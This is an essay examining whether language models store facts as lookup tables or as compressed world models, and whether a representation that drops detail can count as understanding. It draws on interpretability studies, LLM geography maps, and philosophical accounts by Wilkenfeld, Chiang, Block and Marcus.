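The 47.9% probably overstates how separate the stores are. Elhelo and colleagues expected a fact to appear in a task once the model could handle 25% of all facts in that task. A model at that level is still bad at the task, and could fail on many facts even if it kept every fact in one perfect store. They addressed this with a second test, which accounted for some facts and some tasks being harder than others. Particular combinations of fact and task still explained 23% of the variation in the final model.

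The researchers then looked for the parts of three other models that supported each combination of fact and task. In one set of results, for countries and their official languages, switching off these parts reduced accuracy on the chosen fact and task by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, or on other facts in the same task, fell by at most 8%. When the researchers removed the country's name from the prompt, restoring the original activations of these parts recovered most or all of the lost accuracy.

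These results show that a fact depends partly on different components in different tasks, but not that each task has a complete copy of the fact. The search rewarded sets of components that affected only one task, and it barred each new set from reusing components from earlier ones, so the sets could not overlap. The components might also carry a fact from a shared store to a particular kind of answer.

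Language models seem to draw on several of these encodings at once when they reason in writing. In one model, switching off the parts used for the task at hand reduced accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the parts used for a different task reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% for reasoned answers. Drawing on several encodings could explain why reasoning lets a model recover facts that it cannot otherwise produce.

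### What else changes when the Eiffel Tower moves?

After an edit like the one that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model that works out its answers from a map should also put the tower in Italy and near the Tiber. If it uses a table, only the edited answer should change. (Its currency would be a useless question, because France and Italy both use the euro.)

Editing a fact usually has narrow effects. In a 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues tested many such consequences and found that the editing methods of the time often failed to change the related answers. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Edits also tend to work in only one direction, as Berglund and colleagues note about the method that moved the tower.

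Elhelo and colleagues' results suggest that this happens because a fact can have partly separate encodings for different tasks, so changing one can leave the others in place. The researchers warn that attempts to delete knowledge from a model can also leave some encodings in place, and report that Ye and colleagues observed this in 2025.

A model's failure to infer the consequences of an edited fact is weaker evidence for a lookup table than its failure to reverse a fact it has learned. The edit might change only the last step between "Eiffel Tower" and the name of a city, and leave an organised world model untouched. To rule this out, researchers would have to teach the model the new location in many forms, through ordinary training, and then ask it about consequences that none of the training texts contained.

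### Addition in base nine

Changing the rules of a familiar task is another way to test whether a model has learned a method or a set of answers. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, where nine is written "10", the same sum is 100. A person who understands carrying can adapt, but a table of base-ten sums would still give 89.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models eleven tasks of this kind. They included arithmetic in other bases, chess with knights and bishops starting on each other's squares, and programming in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero. The models generally did better than guessing under the new rules but much worse than under the familiar ones. The researchers also asked extra questions to check whether the models had understood the change.

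That result fits a mixture of general methods and rules tied to familiar cases, since a strict table would fail completely and a fully general method should hardly be affected. People would do worse in base nine too, especially in their heads, so a drop alone doesn't show that a model lacks understanding. These models are several generations old. Current ones can write long calculations before they answer, which should help a great deal with carrying, so the size of the drop in 2023 is a poor guide to what current models can do.

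### A city known only by its distances

The clearest evidence that a language model holds more than a table of separate answers comes from a 2024 study by Treutlein and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on scattered facts about the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, identified only by a code number. No text mentioned the city's name, country or food. A model that stored each fact separately would have only the distances, whereas one that organised them like a map could combine them to work out which city it was.

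The model could say that the city was Paris and use this to answer questions about the country the city was in. It did so without written reasoning and without any of the distances in the prompt, drawing on facts spread over many training texts. In other experiments, models worked out the rule behind a mathematical function from separate examples, or recognised from individual tosses that a coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

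After training on distances, Park's small network could answer only distance questions about its invented Atlantic cities. Treutlein and colleagues' model used what it had learned from distances to answer quite different questions. An important difference is that this model had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect the code number to the city.

This leaves one explanation that doesn't require a map. The model may have stored many distances from Paris during its original training and matched the new distances to that list. Recognising a match takes more than looking up one entry, but it doesn't require coordinates. A stronger test would place the unnamed city where no real city exists, then ask which country it is in, which direction the coast is in and what the climate is like.

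### A map of the Earth, one point at a time

An informal experiment from August 2025 tried to draw the map inside a language model. The author took points on a grid of latitude and longitude and asked the model about each one separately, with the instruction to reply only "Land" or "Water". A grid with a point every two degrees has 180 × 90 = 16,200 points. Where the model's probabilities were available, each point's shade came from

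p(land) = P(Land) / (P(Land) + P(Water))

For some models the author had to estimate this from a few repeated answers. The model had no access to an image or to its earlier replies.

The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with half a billion parameters, put land everywhere on its map. The map from the 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly just showed more land in the north-east. At 7 billion parameters, rough versions of the Americas and Oceania were separate from a large mass where Eurasia should be. In still larger models, Africa and South America became recognisable and the coasts sharper. GPT-4.1 produced one of the best maps.

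The smaller models produced smooth blobs of land about the size of continents. Text that gives coordinates mostly gives them for named places, such as cities, so a lookup table built from such text should instead produce spikes of land at those places, with guesses or a default answer in between.

Heavy compression should produce blobs like these. An ellipse takes five numbers to describe: two for its centre, two for its length and width, and one for its tilt. Eight ellipses take 40 numbers and can give roughly the right answer for most of the 16,200 points. The errors then cluster along the coasts. More capacity for geography would sharpen the coasts first and add islands later, much as we see in the maps of larger models.

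A shortage of space cannot fully explain the blobs. The complete grid needs at most 16,200 bits, one for each yes-or-no answer. At 2 bits per parameter, it would fit into 8,100 parameters, about a millionth of the 7-billion-parameter model. The training text probably did little to make the model learn the grid.

### Could lists of coordinates produce the same blobs?

The training text almost certainly included encyclopedia articles and public databases with the coordinates of many places. A model could have stored some of these and answered questions about other places by using the nearest examples. Averaging over nearby examples turns isolated points into smooth regions, so smoothness alone doesn't prove that the model has a map of continents. Such a store would be more than a lookup table, because its entries would help answer questions about neighbouring points, but it might contain no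 information about geography beyond which pairs of numbers go with land.

Some maps also contain patterns that come from the numbers in the coordinates rather than from geography. One has a cross running through the points where latitude and longitude are the same number. Further training could also change a model's map a great deal. A version of Qwen trained for programming produced a much worse map than the ordinary version of the same size. A poor map may also understate what a model has learned, since many people who could sketch the continents would struggle to say whether 14° south, 52° west is on land.

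A good control would use a model whose training text is public. Researchers could collect every coordinate in that text, build a program that answers from the nearest listed places, and compare its map with the model's. The comparison should focus on points far from any listed place, where stored coordinates help least. If the model did no better than the program there, the coordinate lists would explain the blobs.

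If it did better, a second test could show whether the map is connected to the model's other knowledge. Researchers could ask the model how far apart cities are and whether someone who travels a given distance north and east from Paris ends up on land. They could also ask it to draw the coasts. If the model uses one shared map and makes Australia too large on the grid, it should also overestimate the distance from Perth to Sydney and draw the coast too far out. If those errors are unrelated, the model has several partial accounts of the same geography, as Elhelo and colleagues' results on facts would lead us to expect.

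## Can a representation that drops detail count as understanding?

A representation that drops detail can count as understanding if the system that holds it can still work out what it needs to know. The representation doesn't understand anything by itself, but together with the ability to use it, it may count as understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a good map of Midtown Manhattan as a *vehicle* of understanding, because a person can use it to grasp how the streets run.

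Understanding also differs from knowledge. Someone can know that it is raining and know almost nothing else about rain, so pieces of knowledge can stand alone, like entries in a lookup table. Understanding usually involves connections, such as the one between a knock to the table and a spilled cup of coffee. It also differs from the feeling of having understood, which the philosopher Henk de Regt argued is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A system that understands in this sense may or may not be conscious, since it might connect facts and reason from them without any experience of doing so.

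### The case for yes

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone understands a subject to the extent that they can work out the answers they need about it, including new ones, from a more compact store of information.
2. A compact store can leave out detail and still be enough for this, if the missing detail doesn't matter for the purpose or follows from the rest.
3. Therefore, a representation that drops detail can be enough for understanding, relative to that purpose.

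Human memory offers plenty of examples of the second premise, so most of the dispute is about the first. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defends a version of the first premise in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). He points out that students who have just crammed for a logic exam may have memorised a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that their teacher doesn't remember, but the teacher can rebuild it from a few basic facts and general methods. For Wilkenfeld, to understand something is to have such a *kernel* of stored information and be able to generate the rest from it.

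He contrasts this with a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost.

Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a matter of degree. One person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. To measure length, he borrows the idea of *minimum description length*:

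total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

Here H is a general hypothesis about the data D. The first term is the length of H, and the second is the length of what we must add to H to recover D exactly.

A string of 1,000 zeros and ones that alternates except for ten wrong digits takes 1,000 bits to write out digit by digit. The rule "alternate, starting with 0" takes only a few bits, and identifying the ten exceptions takes about 78 more. Someone who remembers the rule but forgets the exceptions still gets 990 digits right.

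Dropping the second term can even be an advantage, because measurements contain random errors, and a formula complicated enough to reproduce every error will predict new measurements badly. Wilkenfeld illustrates this with 22 data points that roughly follow a simple curve. He concedes that, by his own measure, a more complicated formula could give a better understanding of those 22 points if nobody cared about any others. The simple curve is better only because we usually care about other points too.

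### Short theories and useful falsehoods

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin expressed a similar view in the slogan that comprehension is compression. He treats a scientific theory as a computer program that outputs the observations. The theory explains the observations only if the program is shorter than they are, so a program that merely lists them explains nothing. No general method can find the shortest program for any given data, so we can tell that one explanation is shorter than another but can rarely be sure that it is the shortest possible.

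The shortest theory isn't always the one people understand best. Logicians can build all the usual connectives from a single one, the Sheffer stroke, where p | q means "not both p and q". "If p then q" then becomes

p | (q | q)

Paul Humphreys argued that systems of this kind are more unified than ordinary logic but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld agrees, and adds that most people can learn them only by rote. Wilkenfeld's account is therefore stricter than Chaitin's slogan, because it requires the kernel to suit the mind that will unpack it.

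A kernel may not even have to be true. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. The usual model behind it treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, which is true of no real gas. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that such idealisations can give understanding although they are false, because they bring out the features that matter. Kareem Khalifa, however, thinks the false parts contribute nothing. Wilkenfeld leans towards Khalifa's view and includes accuracy in his definition, but he would remove it if Elgin were right.

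Both sides accept that physicists simplify to understand gases. A physicist also knows that the ideal gas law fails for a gas about to turn liquid. Someone who applied the law to every gas would understand less, despite using the same formula.

### Judging what is kept by what it is for

The argument fails without the purpose mentioned in Premise 2. Someone who can list the fonts in a logic textbook has information about the book, but not the kind that matters to an examiner. In Wilkenfeld's subtler example, whether someone understands why two people became friends may depend on whether we need a speaker for a psychology conference or someone to help us get through a party.

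As with the cost of errors in rate-distortion theory, we have to choose the purpose before we look at what the memory has kept.

This makes "Does the network understand Othello?" an incomplete question. Some Othello networks tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. This hardly matters for a network that only has to predict legal moves, but a player who wants to win needs to tell those boards apart.

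### A zip file understands nothing

A zip file compresses text without understanding it, so understanding can't simply be compression. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang describes a contest that links the two. The Hutter Prize rewards people for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia without losing any information. The zip format reduces the file to about 300 megabytes, and the best entry when Chiang wrote reached 115. Marcus Hutter, who funds the prize, believes that the greatest compression requires understanding the text.

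The reply is that a zip file can only give back the text that went into it, but the first premise requires new answers. Chiang's own example of a file of a million worked sums shows the difference. Any compression program can shrink the file, but the best way to compress it is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program. The calculator can reproduce the file and also do sums that were never in it.

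Wilkenfeld instead replies that his account is about people, who could hardly ever store a proof usefully as a pattern of repeated symbols. This answers the zip file objection, but it builds the limits of human memory into the definition of understanding. We therefore can't use his definition to decide whether a machine understands, whereas requiring new answers works for both people and machines.

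### A formula can work without being grasped

Applying compact rules to new cases may not be enough for understanding. A calculator does this, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. A student can also put numbers into F = ma, the law that force equals mass times acceleration, without knowing what the letters mean.

Wilkenfeld would say that most of the kernel is missing in such cases. Someone who knows only which button starts a prediction program understands very little, because the program makes the predictions. For Wilkenfeld, understanding also requires knowing which information is relevant. A student who grasps F = ma can say that the same push speeds up a full shopping trolley less than an empty one, and that the trolley's colour makes no difference. De Regt makes a similar point about scientists, who can often say what kind of result a theory predicts without calculating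 it.

This reply makes the standard harder to meet. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 first memorised sums, then switched to a general method, a change known as grokking. But it did only that one task, and nothing suggests it could recognise when a problem called for addition. By this standard it understands very little, even though its method is compact and correct.

### False details, stated with confidence

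In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine. The three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. Chiang explains that the machine saved space by storing one image for patches that looked alike, and the three labels were similar enough that it stored only one of them. Blurred labels would have warned the workers that detail was missing, but these were sharp. Language models can mislead people in the same way when they fill a gap with a plausible sentence.

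Losing a detail and hiding the loss by filling in a false one are separate faults, and people commit both. Students who remember "sleep" from a list of related words that never included it are wrong about the word, but they have understood what the list was about. So a false detail doesn't show that a system understands nothing.

A false detail does count against the system, though. Wilkenfeld adds a condition that the kernel must not generate too much false information. Without this condition, the best kernel would be a contradiction, because every statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic. How much a false detail matters again depends on the purpose, and areas matter a great deal on a floor plan.

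A system that compresses what it knows can still indicate what it has lost. If it has forgotten a date, it can leave it blank, give a range or say that it is guessing. Physicists who use the ideal gas law know which of its assumptions are false, but the copier kept no record of which labels it had replaced. A system that cannot distinguish what it remembers from what it has filled in may understand its subject fairly well, but it will be bad at judging which of its answers are reliable.

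### A blurry image of the web

Chiang's main argument is that ChatGPT is much like "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". He asks us to imagine storing all that text on a server with 1% of the space it needs. We would have to keep statistical regularities and throw away the exact words, so we could ask for the gist of a page but not for a quotation.

He also explains why a chatbot seems to understand. Teachers take it as a good sign when students put something in their own words, and a chatbot that has lost the original wording has to rephrase. Even a program that stored the web perfectly would impress us less if it answered with quotations.

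His evidence against real understanding was GPT-3's arithmetic. The model almost always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but with five-digit numbers it was right only 10% of the time. It didn't seem to carry the one, although the web is full of explanations of how to do it.

This was a fair test of GPT-3, but that model is now several generations old, and later models can write out long calculations step by step. The addition network also shows that a network trained only on examples can find a general method, and a network can lose the original examples and still have learned the rule behind them.

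The blog post *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (Computational Complexity, 2023) objects to the JPEG comparison. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, much as a factory removes water from orange juice, and the chatbot later adds new randomness to produce another version. This analogy fits wording well, since there are many equally good ways to explain supply and demand, but it fits dates poorly. A battle happened in a particular year, and a chatbot that has lost the year can't restore it by adding randomness.

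Chiang also said he would give up the comparison if models began to produce text as good as the text they learned from, because repeatedly saving a JPEG makes it worse. Developers now routinely train models on text that other models wrote. This doesn't fully meet his condition, because they often filter the text or check the answers first, which brings in information from outside the model.

### A machine that converses from a table

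Everything so far assumes that how a system produces its answers matters, but some researchers disagree. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) argues that looking inside a system tells us nothing useful about its understanding that we can't learn from how well it answers questions.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, offers the classic counterexample. Block imagines a large team that lists every conversation two people could type in an hour where one side always replies sensibly, and stores the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After the person replies, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

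This machine could hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but nobody who knew his method would call him a genius.

Block concludes that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence, however wide the range of questions it covers. He rules out only certain ways of producing answers, so Martians with minds very different from ours could still be intelligent. His argument is about intelligence, but it applies just as well to understanding.

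The obvious reply is that no such machine could exist. Block gives the numbers himself. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the number of possible strings is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. A more economical table would store just one reply to each remark. With 50 remarks from the human side, it would still have about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

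Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He also suggests that a smaller machine with some stored conversations and a bag of tricks might do as well as a bored or distracted person.

Both sides are right. Block shows that behaving intelligently is not the same as being intelligent, but behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence because the lookup table would have to be so large. Even a table that only covered replies to every possible opening remark would have 10¹⁵ entries. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a trillion parameters holds 3.6 × 10¹² bits, which is less than 1% of one bit per entry. If a network of that size replies sensibly to opening remarks chosen at random from the full set, it must be doing something other than looking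 up the replies.

A system that answers questions well without a lookup table need not have a world model. It could use Block's bag of tricks, which is close to what researchers now call a bag of heuristics. Real conversations and exams also draw on a small set of familiar questions, which a table could largely cover. Good answers are therefore strong evidence of something more than a table only when the questions are varied and new.

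The computer scientists Newell and Simon said that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Block considers adding to the definition of intelligence a requirement that a system reply sensibly without such a search. He points out that we could then no longer judge intelligence by behaviour alone, because the definition would set a condition on what happens inside the machine. The change would also bring the definition closer to the compression theories. Block says that his machine substitutes memory for intelligence, and in Wilkenfeld's terms it has everything except a kernel.

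### Three levels of understanding in a network

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look inside networks and find three levels of understanding.

The first is *conceptual*. A network connects many descriptions of one thing to a single internal *feature*, which they describe as a direction in its activations. Their example is a feature that researchers found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in different wordings and languages, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model steered every conversation to the bridge, and even gave the Golden Gate Bridge as its answer when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

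The second level is understanding the *state of the world*. The network links features into facts, such as "Michael Jordan is a basketball player", and tracks what changes. Othello-GPT's representation of the board would belong here.

At the third level, *principled* understanding, the network stops relying on separate memorised facts and finds a rule that connects them, as in grokking. Beckmann and Queloz cite a study by DeMoss and colleagues that measured the complexity of networks during grokking. Complexity rose while the networks memorised examples and fell just as they began to generalise, as the compression theories predict.

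Each level drops some kind of detail. The feature for the bridge doesn't record how a sentence describes it, and the rule for addition makes it unnecessary to store individual sums. Dropping these details allows one representation to serve many cases.

The evidence is uneven. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether the usual method of finding features reveals the ones a network uses. The clearest cases of the third level come from small networks trained on arithmetic. At the second level, a language model may recall a fact in one direction but not the reverse, or for one kind of question but not another.

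Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that networks understand as people do. They point to *parallel mechanisms*, where a network has several ways of doing the same task. They conclude that finding out how networks work and developing concepts that fit them is more useful than asking the yes-or-no question of whether they understand.

### Dominoes, proofs and atoms

Even an accurate world model may not be enough for understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue this in *Beyond World Models* with three cases from the philosophy of science. They treat a world model as a representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules for how those states change.

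The first is a computer that Douglas Hofstadter imagined, built from dominoes that spring back up after they fall. It tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes and tips the first. A wave of falling dominoes runs down one track if the computer finds a divisor and down another if it finds none.

Suppose we ask why a certain domino on the divisor track never falls. "Because 641 is prime" is a much better answer than "because its neighbour never fell, and neither did the one before that", though both are true. We can get the second answer from a model that tracks every domino.

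The second case is mathematical proof. A system could check that every step follows from the previous ones and still not understand the proof. Henri Poincaré wrote that most people also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. In 1990, Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (for example, 13 = 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can check it easily but struggle to understand it, because checking doesn't show them which step is the key one or why anyone would have thought of it.

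The third case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Bohr proposed it to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that someone who doesn't know what the theory was meant to explain has not understood it as the solution to a problem, even if they can picture every jump. The network that predicted orbits but didn't apply what it had learned to forces had a related gap.

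Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the objection that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. They answer that if a state can be anything, no failure could count against world models, and the theory explains understanding only by building it into the states. One reviewer of their paper called their argument circular, saying that they define world models narrowly and then find them too narrow. Gupta and Pruthi replied that they had used the level of detail usual in research on each subject.

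The reviewer has a point. A particular network may turn out not to represent primality, or not to use it. Researchers could look for the property with a simple probe, change the network's representation of it, and see whether the predicted dominoes change too. The idea is therefore still testable when abstract states are allowed, as long as researchers say in advance which state they are looking for.

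The domino case still shows that a world model can track the wrong things. A record of every domino's position is enormous and doesn't help with the next number, whereas the idea of a prime number is compact and applies to every number. The purpose matters here too, since someone repairing a stuck domino needs to know about the neighbouring dominoes and has no use for prime numbers.

The proof case is weaker as an argument about what machines can do. Another reviewer noted that Google's Gemini Deep Think had solved five International Mathematical Olympiad problems in ordinary language within four and a half hours. Solving them takes more than checking steps. But the result doesn't contradict Gupta and Pruthi, because they say explicitly that AI systems may come to understand in ways beyond world models.

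### Marcus's demand for stable, updatable models

Marcus denied that a probe had found a map in Llama 2. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), he says he would accept an internal picture of part of the world that is lasting, stable and open to correction, so that ideally it is always current.

His example is an ant that keeps track of its position as it wanders. An ant that ends up 30 metres east and 40 metres north of home is 50 metres away, whatever route it took. It needs only two running totals, one for each axis, to walk straight back. The ant can forget almost the entire route, so Marcus's standard allows a memory to drop detail. But the ant must be able to update the totals at every step.

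Language models meet only part of this demand. Their weights persist, but a conversation changes only their activations, which don't last unless another system stores them. When researchers edit one fact in the weights, related facts often stay as they were.

Marcus also reports Ernest Davis's objection that the map in Llama 2 represents longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, with ends that don't meet as they do on a globe. Fiji, at about 178° east, and Samoa, at about 172° west, are 10 degrees apart, but 350 degrees apart on that line. The straight line may come from the probe, though. Researchers had trained it to produce a single number, so it would have given a straight line even if the network stored longitude as a circle.

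Games test whether an internal model stays up to date. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a blog post about a chess benchmark, says that leading language models still play illegal moves because they lose track of the board. This is weak evidence, partly because a chatbot wrote the post's summary. Some chess networks have also made illegal moves even though a probe could read from their activations a board position in which those moves were illegal, so an illegal move doesn't prove that the network had no representation of the board.

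Earlier in this dispute, Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* replied that people have world models only in the sense that their messy habits of thought, when they work well, approximate one. The experiments with impossible mazes support this. If Marcus's standard required perfect stability, most people would fail it too. The standard is more useful as a set of questions about how long a representation lasts, how much it drifts, and how far a correction spreads.

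### A student who has forgotten the dates

A student might be able to explain the course of the First World War but have forgotten all its dates, while a classmate might have memorised only a timeline.

The student has lost less than it seems. Suppose she knows of 50 events, all on different days. There were nearly 1,600 days between the assassination that set off the war and the armistice, so recording the 50 dates takes about 532 bits. Recording only the order of the events takes log₂(50!), or about 214 bits. If she has forgotten the dates but can still put the events in order, she has kept about 40% of the information in the dates.

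She may not need to store the order either. She remembers that Germany moved troops from the Russian front for a major attack in the west, hoping to win before American soldiers arrived in large numbers. From this she can work out that Russia had stopped fighting before the attack and that the United States had already entered the war.

| Criterion | What the student has to show | How she does |
|---|---|---|
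| Wilkenfeld's kernel | She can work out useful facts that she didn't store | Passes for causes and order, fails for exact dates |
| Chaitin's compression | Her account is shorter than the facts it yields | Passes, except for the dates |
| Elgin's idealisations | Her simplifications, such as "Germany wanted", bring out what mattered | Passes if she knows where they mislead |
| Block's condition | She doesn't just look up stored answers | Passes, unless she has memorised the explanation too |
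| Beckmann and Queloz's levels | She has concepts, facts and principles | Has all three, with some facts missing |
| Gupta and Pruthi's cases | She can say why things happened, as well as what came next | Passes if she knows what problems each government faced |
| Marcus's demand | Her account lasts, and changes when she learns something new | One exam can't show this |

The classmate would be better at dating letters from the front for an archivist, but would have no way to narrow down a date that was missing from the timeline.

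A teacher could test the student on Marcus's criterion by telling her that one event happened earlier than she thought and questioning her a week later. If she has an organised account, she should also have changed her mind about what caused the event and what followed from it, whereas the classmate would have changed only one line of the timeline.

Wilkenfeld tried something similar on himself. He had forgotten who Archduke Franz Ferdinand was and who killed him, but he remembered that the killing started the war. He inferred that the archduke must have been important and that the assassins must have been foreigners. He then looked up the facts and counted both guesses as correct, because the archduke was heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary and the killer was a Bosnian Serb. But Austria-Hungary had annexed Bosnia in 1908, so the killer was a subject of the empire, and the second guess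 was wrong even though it was a reasonable inference from the gist.
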